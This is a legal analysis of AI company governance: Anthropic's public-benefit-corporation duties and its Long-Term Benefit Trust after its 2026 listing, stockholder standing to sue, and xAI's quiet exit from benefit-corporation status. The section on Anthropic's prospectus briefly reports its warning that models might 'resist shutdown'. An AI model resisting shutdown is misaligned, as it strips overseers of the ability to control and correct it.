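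Lawmakers who wanted a Danish-style supervisor could start from the European Law Institute's draft *European Enterprise Foundations Model Law*, which includes articles on a supervisor's right to information, its approval of charter amendments, and "legality supervision." Legality supervision usually means checking whether a board has followed the law and the foundation's charter, without reviewing its business judgment.

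The requirement that amendments be approved is probably the easiest part of Danish and German foundation law for an American state to copy. A Delaware statute could require the OpenAI Foundation's board to get the attorney general's permission before changing the wording of the foundation's mission. This would not make anyone run a safety test, but it would stop the board from quietly rewriting the purpose against which a court might judge a missed test.

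## Anthropic's duties as a Delaware public benefit corporation

No charity regulator oversees Anthropic's mission, so only its stockholders can sue to enforce the balance that Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) statute requires of its directors. Many more stockholders became eligible to sue on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

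### The public benefit in Anthropic's charter

The public benefit in Anthropic's charter is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..." according to the cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company must make before it sells shares to the public.

The charter's earlier wording was different. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic promised in the 2021 version to develop AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." Outsiders can compare the versions because Zach Stein-Perlman obtained them from the State of Delaware, and the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* discusses them. The present wording was in place by October 2023, when *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, quoted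 it. Unlike a Danish commercial foundation, Anthropic did not need a regulator's permission for the change.

The word "long-term" in the charter probably helps a director who wants to be careful, since it is a reason to give up some progress now. But "responsible" is the only word that bears directly on safety, and the charter's benefit also includes developing the technology. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the founders believe Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technical development and sales. A board that shares this belief can defend a fast release as serving the charter's benefit, much as OpenAI's leaders can defend one by saying that widely distributed power is safer.

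### What counts as a public benefit

Section 362 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC's charter to name a specific public benefit, defined as a positive effect, or a "reduction of negative effects," on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. A company could therefore make preventing AI accidents its entire public benefit.

The statute doesn't define how specific the benefit must be. Anthropic's stated benefit covers all present and future people. A narrower benefit, such as "to release no model that fails an independent safety test," would give a judge something to check, but it would also bind the company to a rule that might soon be out of date.

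### Three interests and no ranking

Section 365(a) requires Anthropic's board to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. If a test showed that a new Claude model was better than expected at breaking into computer networks, and the fix would take three months, the board would have to weigh all three in deciding whether to delay the release.

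The stockholders have a strong interest in releasing the model. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, at about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. The owners of vulnerable networks would want Anthropic to wait, but some customers might want to use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The charter's public benefit favors caution if the directors stress "responsible," and perhaps speed if they think a less careful competitor is about to release something similar.

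The statute doesn't specify how much weight the directors must give each interest they balance, so they could lawfully delay the model, release it, or offer it only to selected security firms. They would break the law if they didn't balance the interests at all, for example by considering only the stockholders' return.

Anthropic has described this duty in two ways. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to balance the three interests and gives the board "legal latitude." In its registration statement, the company tells investors that it is "required to balance" them. The registration statement is closer to the statute, which uses the word "shall." But *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* fairly describes how the duty works in practice, because directors must balance the interests and may then choose almost any result.

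### When a court would accept the directors' decision

Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. If a hospital lost its records in an attack that Claude helped to carry out, it could sue Anthropic for its losses under ordinary law, but it could not sue the directors for failing to balance its interests.

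The section also treats directors as having met their duties to the company and its stockholders if a balancing decision was informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." That last condition protects nearly any decision a sensible person could defend. In the example above, a judge who would have waited three months would still have to accept the release.

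The requirement that a decision be informed is more useful for safety. If Anthropic's managers never showed the board a model's test results and the board never asked for them, the directors would lose this protection. An ordinary company's directors must also inform themselves, but a PBC's directors have more to learn because they must weigh the interests of the people affected as well as the stockholders' financial interests. A stockholder could therefore use the board's papers to argue that nobody had told the directors what the model could do.

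Under section 365(c), a director who owns the company's stock can still count as disinterested in a balancing decision, because owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held about 245 million Class A shares, including certain stock options, in September 2026, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. That stake does not give him a conflict when the board decides whether a profitable model is safe enough to release, unless it would do so at an ordinary company.

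### Why directors would rarely pay

Delaware lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Large Delaware companies commonly include this waiver. Delaware also lets a company cover a director's legal costs if the director acted in good faith. Under Section 365(c), a director's failure to balance the required interests is neither disloyal nor in bad faith for these purposes, as long as the director had no conflict of interest. A director of a PBC with such a waiver would therefore normally pay no damages for ignoring the public benefit.

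The same sentence limits the rule with the words "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides." A developer that wanted to convince the public it was serious could write into its charter that failing to balance is a breach of loyalty. An attorney general could ask for such a clause in negotiations like those over OpenAI's recapitalization. The clause might make good directors harder to recruit, since they would be risking their own money on decisions that experts disagree about.

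Without that clause, a successful plaintiff would mostly get a court order. The order might block a planned release or require the board to reconsider a decision with the right information.

### Reports every two years

Section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success.

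Anthropic's board chooses both its public-benefit objectives and the standards for measuring progress toward them. The directors could measure progress by safety incidents or by how many scientists use Claude, and either would probably satisfy the statute. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that, according to experts, the governance arrangements in Anthropic's filings give it wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society.

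A charter or bylaw can require more than the statute does, such as annual statements, publication or an outside certifier. OpenAI's agreement with Bonta requires it to publish a report every year. The statute alone does not require Anthropic to publish its statement, although a company with this many stockholders could hardly keep it secret.

Even a weak report could help a plaintiff. If the board announced an objective, such as testing every model for biological risks before release, and then ignored it, a stockholder could cite that objective as the board's own measure of a proper balance.

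### The price of a lawsuit

In an ordinary Delaware company, a stockholder needs only one share to bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. H2O Open Casebook notes that the drafters added a minimum holding for PBCs. Under section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

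At a valuation of $1 trillion, the two tests are far apart:

2% × $1 trillion = $20 billion

$2 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0002%

A listing would therefore cut the value of the stake needed to sue by a factor of 10,000. For any company worth more than $100 million, the $2 million threshold for listed companies is easier to meet than the 2% threshold.

| Value of the company | Holding needed if private | Holding needed if listed | Listed test as a share of the company |
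|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $500 billion (about OpenAI Group's value at the 2025 recapitalization) | $10 billion | $2 million | 0.0004% |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $2 million | 0.0002% |
| $1.1 trillion (Anthropic at its offering price) | $22 billion | $2 million | 0.00018% |

Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic files for IPO* that Anthropic was nearing a $1 trillion valuation while still private. At most 50 holders can each own 2% of a company, and in practice far fewer do. Amazon and Google both qualified at Anthropic. According to The Tech Portal, each held over 9% of the shares, worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. But they had little reason to sue Anthropic for moving too fast. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cloud-computing contracts at $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon,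 so both companies earn more when Anthropic trains and runs more models.

Now $2 million of stock is enough to sue. That was about 24,000 shares at the offering price and about 18,000 at the first day's opening price of $111.50. The $81.3 billion of stock in the offering could be divided into more than 40,000 holdings of that size. Plaintiffs can pool their shares, so a hundred people with $20,000 each would qualify. The test applies on the day they sue, so a later fall in the share price would not end the case.

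The listing may also have enabled insiders to sue. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi, and some of them probably own $2 million in stock. Unexercised options would not count, because the statute refers to outstanding shares. A safety researcher who owned enough shares could sue over a rushed release, which an OpenAI researcher almost certainly could not do while OpenAI Group is private.

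Two bodies exist to protect Anthropic's mission. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors through a single share with no economic rights, so it probably could not meet either test in section 367. The other body is a "public benefit" fund, to which Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock, according to Boston 25 News. If the fund holds those shares itself, it could sue even under the 2% test, but it would be suing the company that funded it.

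### Obstacles after the threshold

A pension fund with $2 million of Anthropic stock would still face the ordinary rules for derivative suits, which section 367 expressly preserves. Section 327, for example, requires a plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the disputed decision. Someone who first bought shares on November 19 cannot sue over a model that Anthropic released in September. The fund would also have to ask the board to bring the claim, or show that too many directors were personally involved to judge the request fairly.

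A stockholder suing to enforce the balancing requirement could not avoid the ownership threshold by calling its claim something else. In 2017 section 367 of the Delaware Code was headed "Derivative suits," but it now covers "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" to enforce that requirement, including suits by stockholders for their own loss.

Before suing, the fund could ask to inspect the board's minutes and papers, which Delaware allows stockholders to do for a proper purpose. That request does not seem to be an action to enforce the balance, so the threshold should not apply to it. If the minutes showed a long discussion of the safety tests, the fund would have little chance of winning and could avoid the cost of a lawsuit.

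### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced its public registration statement on October 26. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in the prospectus and quotes the accompanying warning, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose."

Anthropic also warned investors that models might "resist shutdown" and that new ones could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that Anthropic wants investors to pay for a race toward more independent AI even though it admits that safety may not keep up.

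*Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports a further warning that the company's governance may make it difficult for voting shareholders to replace directors. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through one special share. Public stockholders can't outvote them, so a lawsuit is one of the few ways stockholders can formally pressure the board.

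The prospectus makes some of those lawsuits harder to win. Its first page told investors that Anthropic had to balance their interests against a public benefit, which weakens a complaint that the directors sacrificed profit for safety. Investors who complain that Anthropic neglected safety were also given 93 pages of warnings that it might fail. Buyers misled by a prospectus can sue separately under federal securities law, which has no 2% test, but any money would go to them and would not make a model safer.

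thezvi thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. He also understood it to mean that the company would not slow the pace of AI development on its own. On the day of the listing, Amodei sounded more committed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise to take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe. Section 365(b) would protect the board if it kept that promise at the stockholders' expense. It would also probably protect the board if it broke the promise, provided the directors knew what they were doing and had a reason that a sensible person could accept.

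### The OpenAI Foundation as a stockholder

OpenAI Group had not listed its shares by the time Anthropic did, so its stockholders still need to own 2% of the company to sue. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each own well over 2%, although the Foundation would be suing most of its own directors.

The Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group gives Jennings an indirect way to use benefit-corporation law. She owns no shares, so she cannot bring a section 367 case herself. But the Foundation's right to sue is a charitable asset, and its directors owe the charity a duty of loyalty. If the company's board plainly ignored the public benefit and the Foundation did nothing, she could ask a court to find that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties. Nobody can pressure Amazon or Google in this way as stockholders of Anthropic.

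### Whether the threshold covers OpenAI's safety rule

OpenAI Group's charter also contains the mission-only rule for safety decisions. If the minutes showed that its directors had approved a risky release to meet a revenue target, an employee with a few hundred shares could claim that they had broken the charter. The directors would answer that she needed to own 2% of the company to sue.

The employee has the better argument on the text. Section 367 covers actions to enforce "the balancing requirement of § 365(a)." The safety rule forbids the directors to consider stockholders' money at all, so it involves no balancing, and Delaware courts treat a charter as a contract that stockholders can enforce. Section 365(b) uses a broader phrase, "public benefit provisions," for the charter terms that the PBC law contemplates. The legislature could have used that phrase in section 367 if it had wanted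 to limit suits over all of those terms.

OpenAI would reply that the rule only sets how its directors balance interests in one kind of decision, by giving the mission all of the weight. On that reading, a suit over the rule is a suit over that balancing, and the words "any other type of action" are broad enough to include it. A judge might also worry that plaintiffs could avoid the threshold by suing over some charter clause instead.

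The same disagreement would affect the standard of review. If section 365(b) applied, the directors could win by showing that a sensible person would have approved the release. Otherwise, the court would decide the case on their reason for approving it, even if the release was sensible. The employee would have a much stronger claim than an Anthropic stockholder who could complain only about the general balance, but she would need evidence of what the directors had considered.

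It is less clear whether a charter may suspend the balancing duty at all, since under section 365(a) the board "shall" balance. The best defense of the rule is probably that the duty applies to how the board manages the business as a whole, and OpenAI Group's directors still weigh profit in decisions the rule does not cover. Jennings required the rule, so her office evidently considers it valid, but no court has tested it.

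### No judgment on the balancing duty

Delaware's PBC law took effect on August 1, 2013, and no Delaware court appears to have decided whether a PBC's directors properly balanced the interests the law requires them to weigh. How judges will apply the phrase "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" to a PBC is therefore still a guess based on the text. The closest guide is the deference Delaware judges show ordinary boards, where plaintiffs who challenge an informed and honest decision nearly always lose.

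The lack of cases probably has more to do with plaintiffs than with how well companies have behaved. In a private PBC, the stockholders with the 2% needed to sue are mostly founders and large investors, who can usually get what they want without going to court. Few PBCs have listed their shares. Boston 25 News names the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all much smaller than Anthropic. Lawyers who bring stockholder cases usually take a share of what they recover, and section 365(c) leaves them little to recover.

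Anthropic's listing could change the first of these conditions. With so many qualified stockholders and so much public interest, somebody may well sue the next time a Claude model causes serious harm. The first judgment could easily favor the directors, which would make later suits harder.

### Does the duty do anything?

Critics think the balancing duty has almost no force because directors set their own goals and measure themselves against them, the people the benefit is for cannot sue, and the stockholders who can sue mostly care about the share price. Not For Private Gain also considered the duty too weak to protect OpenAI's mission. According to Fortune (2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried similarly argues that becoming a PBC did not solve the underlying problem with OpenAI's governance.

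The best reply is that the duty forces directors who want section 365(b)'s protection to find out what a model can do to outsiders, which creates a record that a stockholder or regulator can later demand. The duty also stays in place when control of the company changes. Anthropic's filing provides for the possibility that the trust's special share will pass to someone with no commitment to the mission. Even then, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the directors would have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Both points are sound, but the duty would not stop a board from examining the evidence carefully and taking the risk anyway.

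Other scholars value the form because it protects directors who turn down money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Boston 25 News quotes him as calling this "the situation that the public benefit charter is trying to avoid." If a buyer offered far more than Anthropic was worth and planned to drop its safety tests, the directors could refuse and have a good defense against stockholders who wanted the cash.

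One objection is that directors seldom need the shield. The directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, could also hold back a dangerous model by saying that a disaster would be bad for business, and a Delaware judge would hardly ever question that. Anthropic's founders also have enough votes to defeat a hostile bidder. The shield matters most when directors openly choose to make stockholders poorer, even in the long run, and safety decisions at an AI developer could require that choice. If holding back a model meant losing the market to a less careful competitor, a board might have no honest business reason for waiting, and the law for ordinary companies would protect it much less.

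The more serious objection is that the shield protects a reckless choice about as well as a careful one. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly." When it does, section 365 will let Anthropic's directors put the public benefit first despite the cost, but a stockholder who wants to force them to do so will have to show that no sensible person would have agreed with their decision not to.

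## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Stockholders will rarely win a lawsuit over how Anthropic's directors balance profit against safety, so the choice of directors matters a great deal. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect four of the seven. It has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and are supposed to choose directors who take the public benefit seriously.

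### How one share elects four directors

When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round in 2023, it amended its charter to create a special kind of stock, Class T, and gave all of it to the trust. John Morley, a Yale law professor, and two partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini helped design the arrangement and described it on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. At first the trust could elect one of the company's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. The board now has seven seats.

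In September 2026 Anthropic combined the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). The number of shares doesn't matter, because Class T stock pays nothing and normally carries a vote only on the directors the trust elects.

The trust can remove the directors it elects, but it can't tell them how to vote. They have the same balancing duty as the other directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's registration statement denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that they cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them to change the vote.

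Anthropic must notify the trust before it takes certain steps, and loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. On loops' reading, the right to notice is more limited than a power to block decisions, and presumably gives the trustees time to act through their directors.

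Neither example is an ordinary product launch. The trustees might still hear about a risky launch, because they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). But they would be relying on the managers to tell them about it.

### The fourth seat

The voting stockholders together elect the other three directors, and the founders have 50.1% of that vote. The trust's four-to-three majority therefore depends on all four of its seats, and the IPO structure lets others contest one of them. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that one of the four is a "designated" director. If the trust fills that seat, or tries to remove the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let Anthropic's employees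 vote on the decision.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do this job, but according to The Standard, Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company." The exemption lets a founder help overrule the trust. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the founders are expected to control the committee, and that Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on safety only up to a point.

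Suppose the trustees think a new Claude model is too dangerous, but every director wants to release it. The trustees could replace three directors on their own. If the designated director and the three directors elected by stockholders still favored the release, it would go ahead by four votes to three. To block the release, the trustees would have to replace the designated director, which requires the committee's consent or the employees' support.

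thezvi concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees get votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This makes them less likely to vote for their own financial gain, although their charities would still receive more if the share price rose.

The employee vote is a formal version of the staff pressure that brought Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023. A vote would be more orderly, but the trustees would still need the staff's support in a close dispute.

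The founders' special share and the employees' special shares expire together. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. If so, the trust could have its greatest power over people who had no part in creating it.

### Who the trustees are

Trustees serve one-year terms. According to Anthropic (2026), the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. In late October 2026 there were four:

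- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a research group;
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October.

The fifth seat had been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left after about seven months as a trustee to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Kahn describes the trustees as independent of management and investors, but a trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Nothing suggests that this influenced Cuéllar, but a required waiting period between serving as a trustee and working for Anthropic would make the trustees' independence easier to believe.

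thezvi also complains that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The current membership supports this, since none of the four made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, the safety expert now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the trust's first five trustees. In the trust's defense, the trustees choose directors and don't evaluate models, so experience of running institutions is useful. But they also advise on AI risks, and for that the lack of a specialist is a real weakness.

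### A trust without beneficiaries

Courts traditionally refused to uphold a trust that had a purpose but no beneficiaries, because nobody could make the trustees carry out the purpose. The main exception was charitable trusts, which the attorney general could enforce. Delaware now also allows noncharitable purpose trusts. The trust document can name someone to enforce the trust, and if it doesn't, a court can generally appoint someone.

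The LTBT is a purpose trust whose purpose matches the company's. The trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. The trust exists under Delaware common law through a private agreement rather than a certificate filed with the state, and, as loops notes, it doesn't have to make public filings of its own.

### Who may sue the trustees

According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have held "a sufficient percentage of the company's equity for a sufficient period ..." The account does not give the percentage or the period. The $2 million threshold for suits over the directors' balancing duty would not replace this test.

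If only the company and its large stockholders can sue the trustees, enforcement favors the business. Trustees who replaced directors to stop a profitable model would anger large stockholders, and probably the company's managers, and could be sued. If the trustees did nothing while directors ignored a failed safety test, the stock might well rise, and neither the company nor its large stockholders would have much reason to sue. People whom an unsafe model might hurt would have no claim against the trustees.

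A suit against cautious trustees would still be hard to win, because their purpose includes the mission, and a trustee who replaced a director out of honest concern about safety would seem to be serving it. The threat could discourage caution anyway, since trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic may not want to spend years defending a lawsuit. Some stockholders, such as a group of worried employees, might also sue over too little caution if their shares met the required percentage.

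The narrow list also matters when trustees neglect their job. Jay Kreps, a director whom the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. If the trustees left it empty for years, a court could presumably order them to fill it, but only if the company or a qualifying group of stockholders asked.

Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, has no obvious role in enforcing the LTBT, because a charitable trust must serve only charitable purposes and the LTBT's purpose includes Anthropic's pursuit of profit. The trust's Class T share also pays nothing, so there is little charitable property to protect. Jennings could reply that the trust exists to protect "the long-term benefit of humanity," which is about as charitable as OpenAI's mission. A judge would probably still treat the LTBT as a private arrangement, because the trust agreement leaves enforcement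 to the company and its stockholders. If they refused to act, a court might be able to appoint another enforcer, but an outsider would first need standing to request one.

### How stockholders can change the trust

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes Anthropic's description of "failsafe" provisions that allow changes to the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent "if sufficiently large supermajorities of the stockholders agree." Anthropic said it included them because the trust is experimental. The required supermajorities rise as the trust gains power, because Anthropic expects that it will have more experience by then and that the stakes will be higher.

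There is a good case for some override because the trustees choose their own successors. Without one, a trust that became incompetent, or fell under the influence of a competitor or a government, could stay that way.

Anthropic's description gives no percentages. In 2024, the charter filed in Delaware contained voting thresholds for changing the trust, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, but Anthropic has since amended it. In the September 2026 version, loops found nothing that let stockholders override the trust. Converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public when the post appeared on October 7.

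The charter also refers to a voting agreement that the trust seems to have signed. This agreement was not public either, and loops thought it might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic has not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike, since they can apparently overrule, modify or abolish it. That goes a little far, because a majority of stockholders might dislike a decision without being able to assemble the large supermajority needed to reverse it. But the criticism of Anthropic's secrecy about the trust is fair, because outsiders cannot judge how well the trust would withstand pressure without knowing how many votes it takes to change it.

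The founders' special share may have changed who could use the override. If the trust agreement counts votes as Anthropic's general stockholder meetings now do, everyone except the founders has 49.9%. Investors could not reach a supermajority without the founders, but the founders could reach one with some investors' help. If the threshold were 75%, for example, the founders would need this share of the other votes:

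(75 − 50.1) ÷ 49.9 = 49.9%

On that assumption, the trust is well protected from investors who want faster releases, as long as the founders defend it, but much less protected from the founders themselves.

### What the trust has done so far

As far as is known, the trust has used its power only to elect directors. Kreps joined the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, followed. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention the trust, but loops inferred that the trust had elected him, since no other kind of seat was available.

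On April 14, 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes Anthropic's announcement that directors appointed by the trust "now make up a majority of the Board," but gives a qualified yes to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

That majority lasted at most seven weeks, because Kreps resigned in May. The board then had three directors elected by the trust and three others: the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. Under the charter in force before the IPO, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei would normally have decided the matter if the board had split along those lines over a release. loops urged the trustees to fill the seat, and that seems right, since the trust's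 directors were not a majority while it was empty.

According to The Standard, the trust's directors Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the IPO filing. They can examine safety problems in more detail than the full board, although neither has a background in AI research.

The trust does not appear to have removed a director or blocked a release. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the board to consult the trust about changes but left the decision to the board. Anthropic revised that policy in 2026 and paused some of its own work. The trustees do not appear to have said publicly whether they supported either decision. They may have influenced both in private, since advising the company is part of their job, but outsiders cannot tell without minutes or a public statement.

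## How xAI gave up its benefit-corporation status

Anthropic's directors owe their balancing duty only while the company remains a benefit corporation, and a company can lawfully end that status by amending its charter. In the spring of 2024, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, did so without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

### Fourteen months as a benefit corporation

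Musk's xAI filed its articles of incorporation in Nevada on March 9, 2023, according to a page from the state's business register (SilverFlume, *Filing History*, 2023). The page lists xAI as an ordinary for-profit corporation and doesn't mention a public benefit. A Nevada benefit corporation is an ordinary company whose articles contain an extra statement, so someone checking the register would have had to open the articles to learn of xAI's status. The status became news after xAI began rolling out its chatbot, Grok, that November, when Peterson's *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal* reported that xAI was following OpenAI and Anthropic.

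By May 9, 2024, xAI had given up its benefit-corporation status, which it had held for fourteen months. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarizes the CNBC investigation that uncovered the change about fifteen months later, in August 2025, using records filed with Nevada's secretary of state.

In May 2024, Musk was pursuing an earlier version of the lawsuit he lost in 2026. He had filed it in a California state court that February and withdrew it in June, two months before he filed the later suit.

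Even Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, seems not to have known about the change. In May 2025, a year after the status had ended, he described xAI as "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk to help accelerate scientific research via AI," according to MediaPost.

xAI did not restore the status when it merged with X, Musk's social network. By the spring of 2026 SpaceX, his rocket company, had absorbed xAI, according to Malay Mail's *Musk grilled on AI profits at OpenAI trial* (2026).

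### What xAI had promised

The Decoder quotes xAI's purpose as creating "a material positive impact" on society and the environment as a whole. The wording comes almost unchanged from the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*, the state's benefit-corporation law, which gives every benefit corporation the same general purpose, whatever its business. Nevada allows a company to add a specific benefit, such as advancing knowledge, but, unlike Delaware, doesn't require one.

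The directors' duty was also light. Under the Nevada law, they must consider how their decisions affect shareholders, workers, customers, the community and the environment, but they don't have to put any of these first unless the company's articles say it will give priority to a specific benefit. An AI developer could name the prevention of AI accidents as that benefit and promise to put it first. The purpose that The Decoder quotes contains no such commitment.

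MediaPost links the exit to a change in xAI's behavior. A month later the company began running dozens of natural gas turbines to power its data center in Memphis, and by August 2025 it had not installed the pollution controls it had promised. The exit probably made little difference despite the suggestive timing, because a benefit corporation could also have run the turbines as long as its directors had considered the effect on the neighbors. The NAACP, the civil rights group, sued under the Clean Air Act, which applies whether or not a company has a public purpose.

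### The missing benefit report

Nevada requires a benefit corporation to send its shareholders an annual report and post it on its website. The report must describe how the company pursued its public benefit and what hindered it. The board must also say whether it thinks the company failed in any material respect. xAI did not deliver these reports, according to MediaPost.

xAI may have owed only one benefit report, which is due within 120 days of the end of the financial year. If xAI's year ended on December 31, its report for 2023 was due by April 29, 2024. xAI had given up its benefit-corporation status by May 9, ten days later. The timing may be a coincidence, and xAI has given no public reason for the change. But a company that wanted to avoid publishing the report would have had good reason to give up the status that spring.

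The report would not have been an independent check, because xAI would have assessed itself against a standard written by an independent organization, and nobody would have had to audit the result. The standard must cover social and environmental performance in general, so it might not have covered how xAI tested its models. The Decoder overstated the law when it wrote that an outsider had to assess xAI's compliance every year.

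A director, or a shareholder with at least 2% of any class of xAI's stock, could have sued over the missing report and asked a court to order xAI to publish it. It is less clear that they could do so now. Nevada law defines a benefit corporation as one whose status "has not been terminated," so xAI could argue that nobody can bring such a claim against a company that has given up that status.

### How a company leaves in Nevada

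A Nevada company gives up benefit-corporation status by deleting from its articles the statement that it is a benefit corporation. Two-thirds of the votes in every class of stock must be in favor, including classes that normally have no vote. If a company had issued a small class of non-voting shares to its employees, holders of just over a third of that class could block the change. The company may set a higher threshold in its articles but not a lower one.

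A merger that would end the status requires the same vote, as does a sale of substantially all the company's property outside its usual business. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation when SpaceX absorbed it, and the deal had ended that status, each class of xAI's shareholders would have had to approve the deal by a two-thirds vote.

xAI has not published a count of its vote. If it followed the statute, its investors must have known about the change and supported it by a wide margin. The exit was secret only from people outside the company, who had no vote.

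In Nevada, when an ordinary company becomes a benefit corporation, a shareholder who objects can require it to buy their shares at market value. The section on giving up that status includes no such right, although Nevada's general law on dissenting shareholders may provide one in some cases. An investor who bought shares because of the mission may therefore end up owning part of an ordinary company.

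### How Delaware made it easier

Delaware had a similar rule until 2020. A PBC needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to become an ordinary company, and an ordinary company needed the same vote to become a PBC. Now each change needs only a majority of all the stock entitled to vote, unless the company's charter requires more. *2020 Proposed Amendments to the General Corporation Law* (2020), by the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, explains that this majority is the default for any charter amendment. Because the majority is of all the stock entitled to vote, not voting has the same effect as voting no.

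| | Nevada | Delaware before 2020 | Delaware now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote needed to leave | Two-thirds of every class, including non-voting shares | Two-thirds of the voting stock | A majority of the voting stock |
| Buyout for a stockholder who objects to joining | Yes | Yes, except at most listed companies | No automatic right |
| Buyout for a stockholder who objects to leaving | None in the benefit-corporation law | None, except in some mergers | None, except in some mergers |

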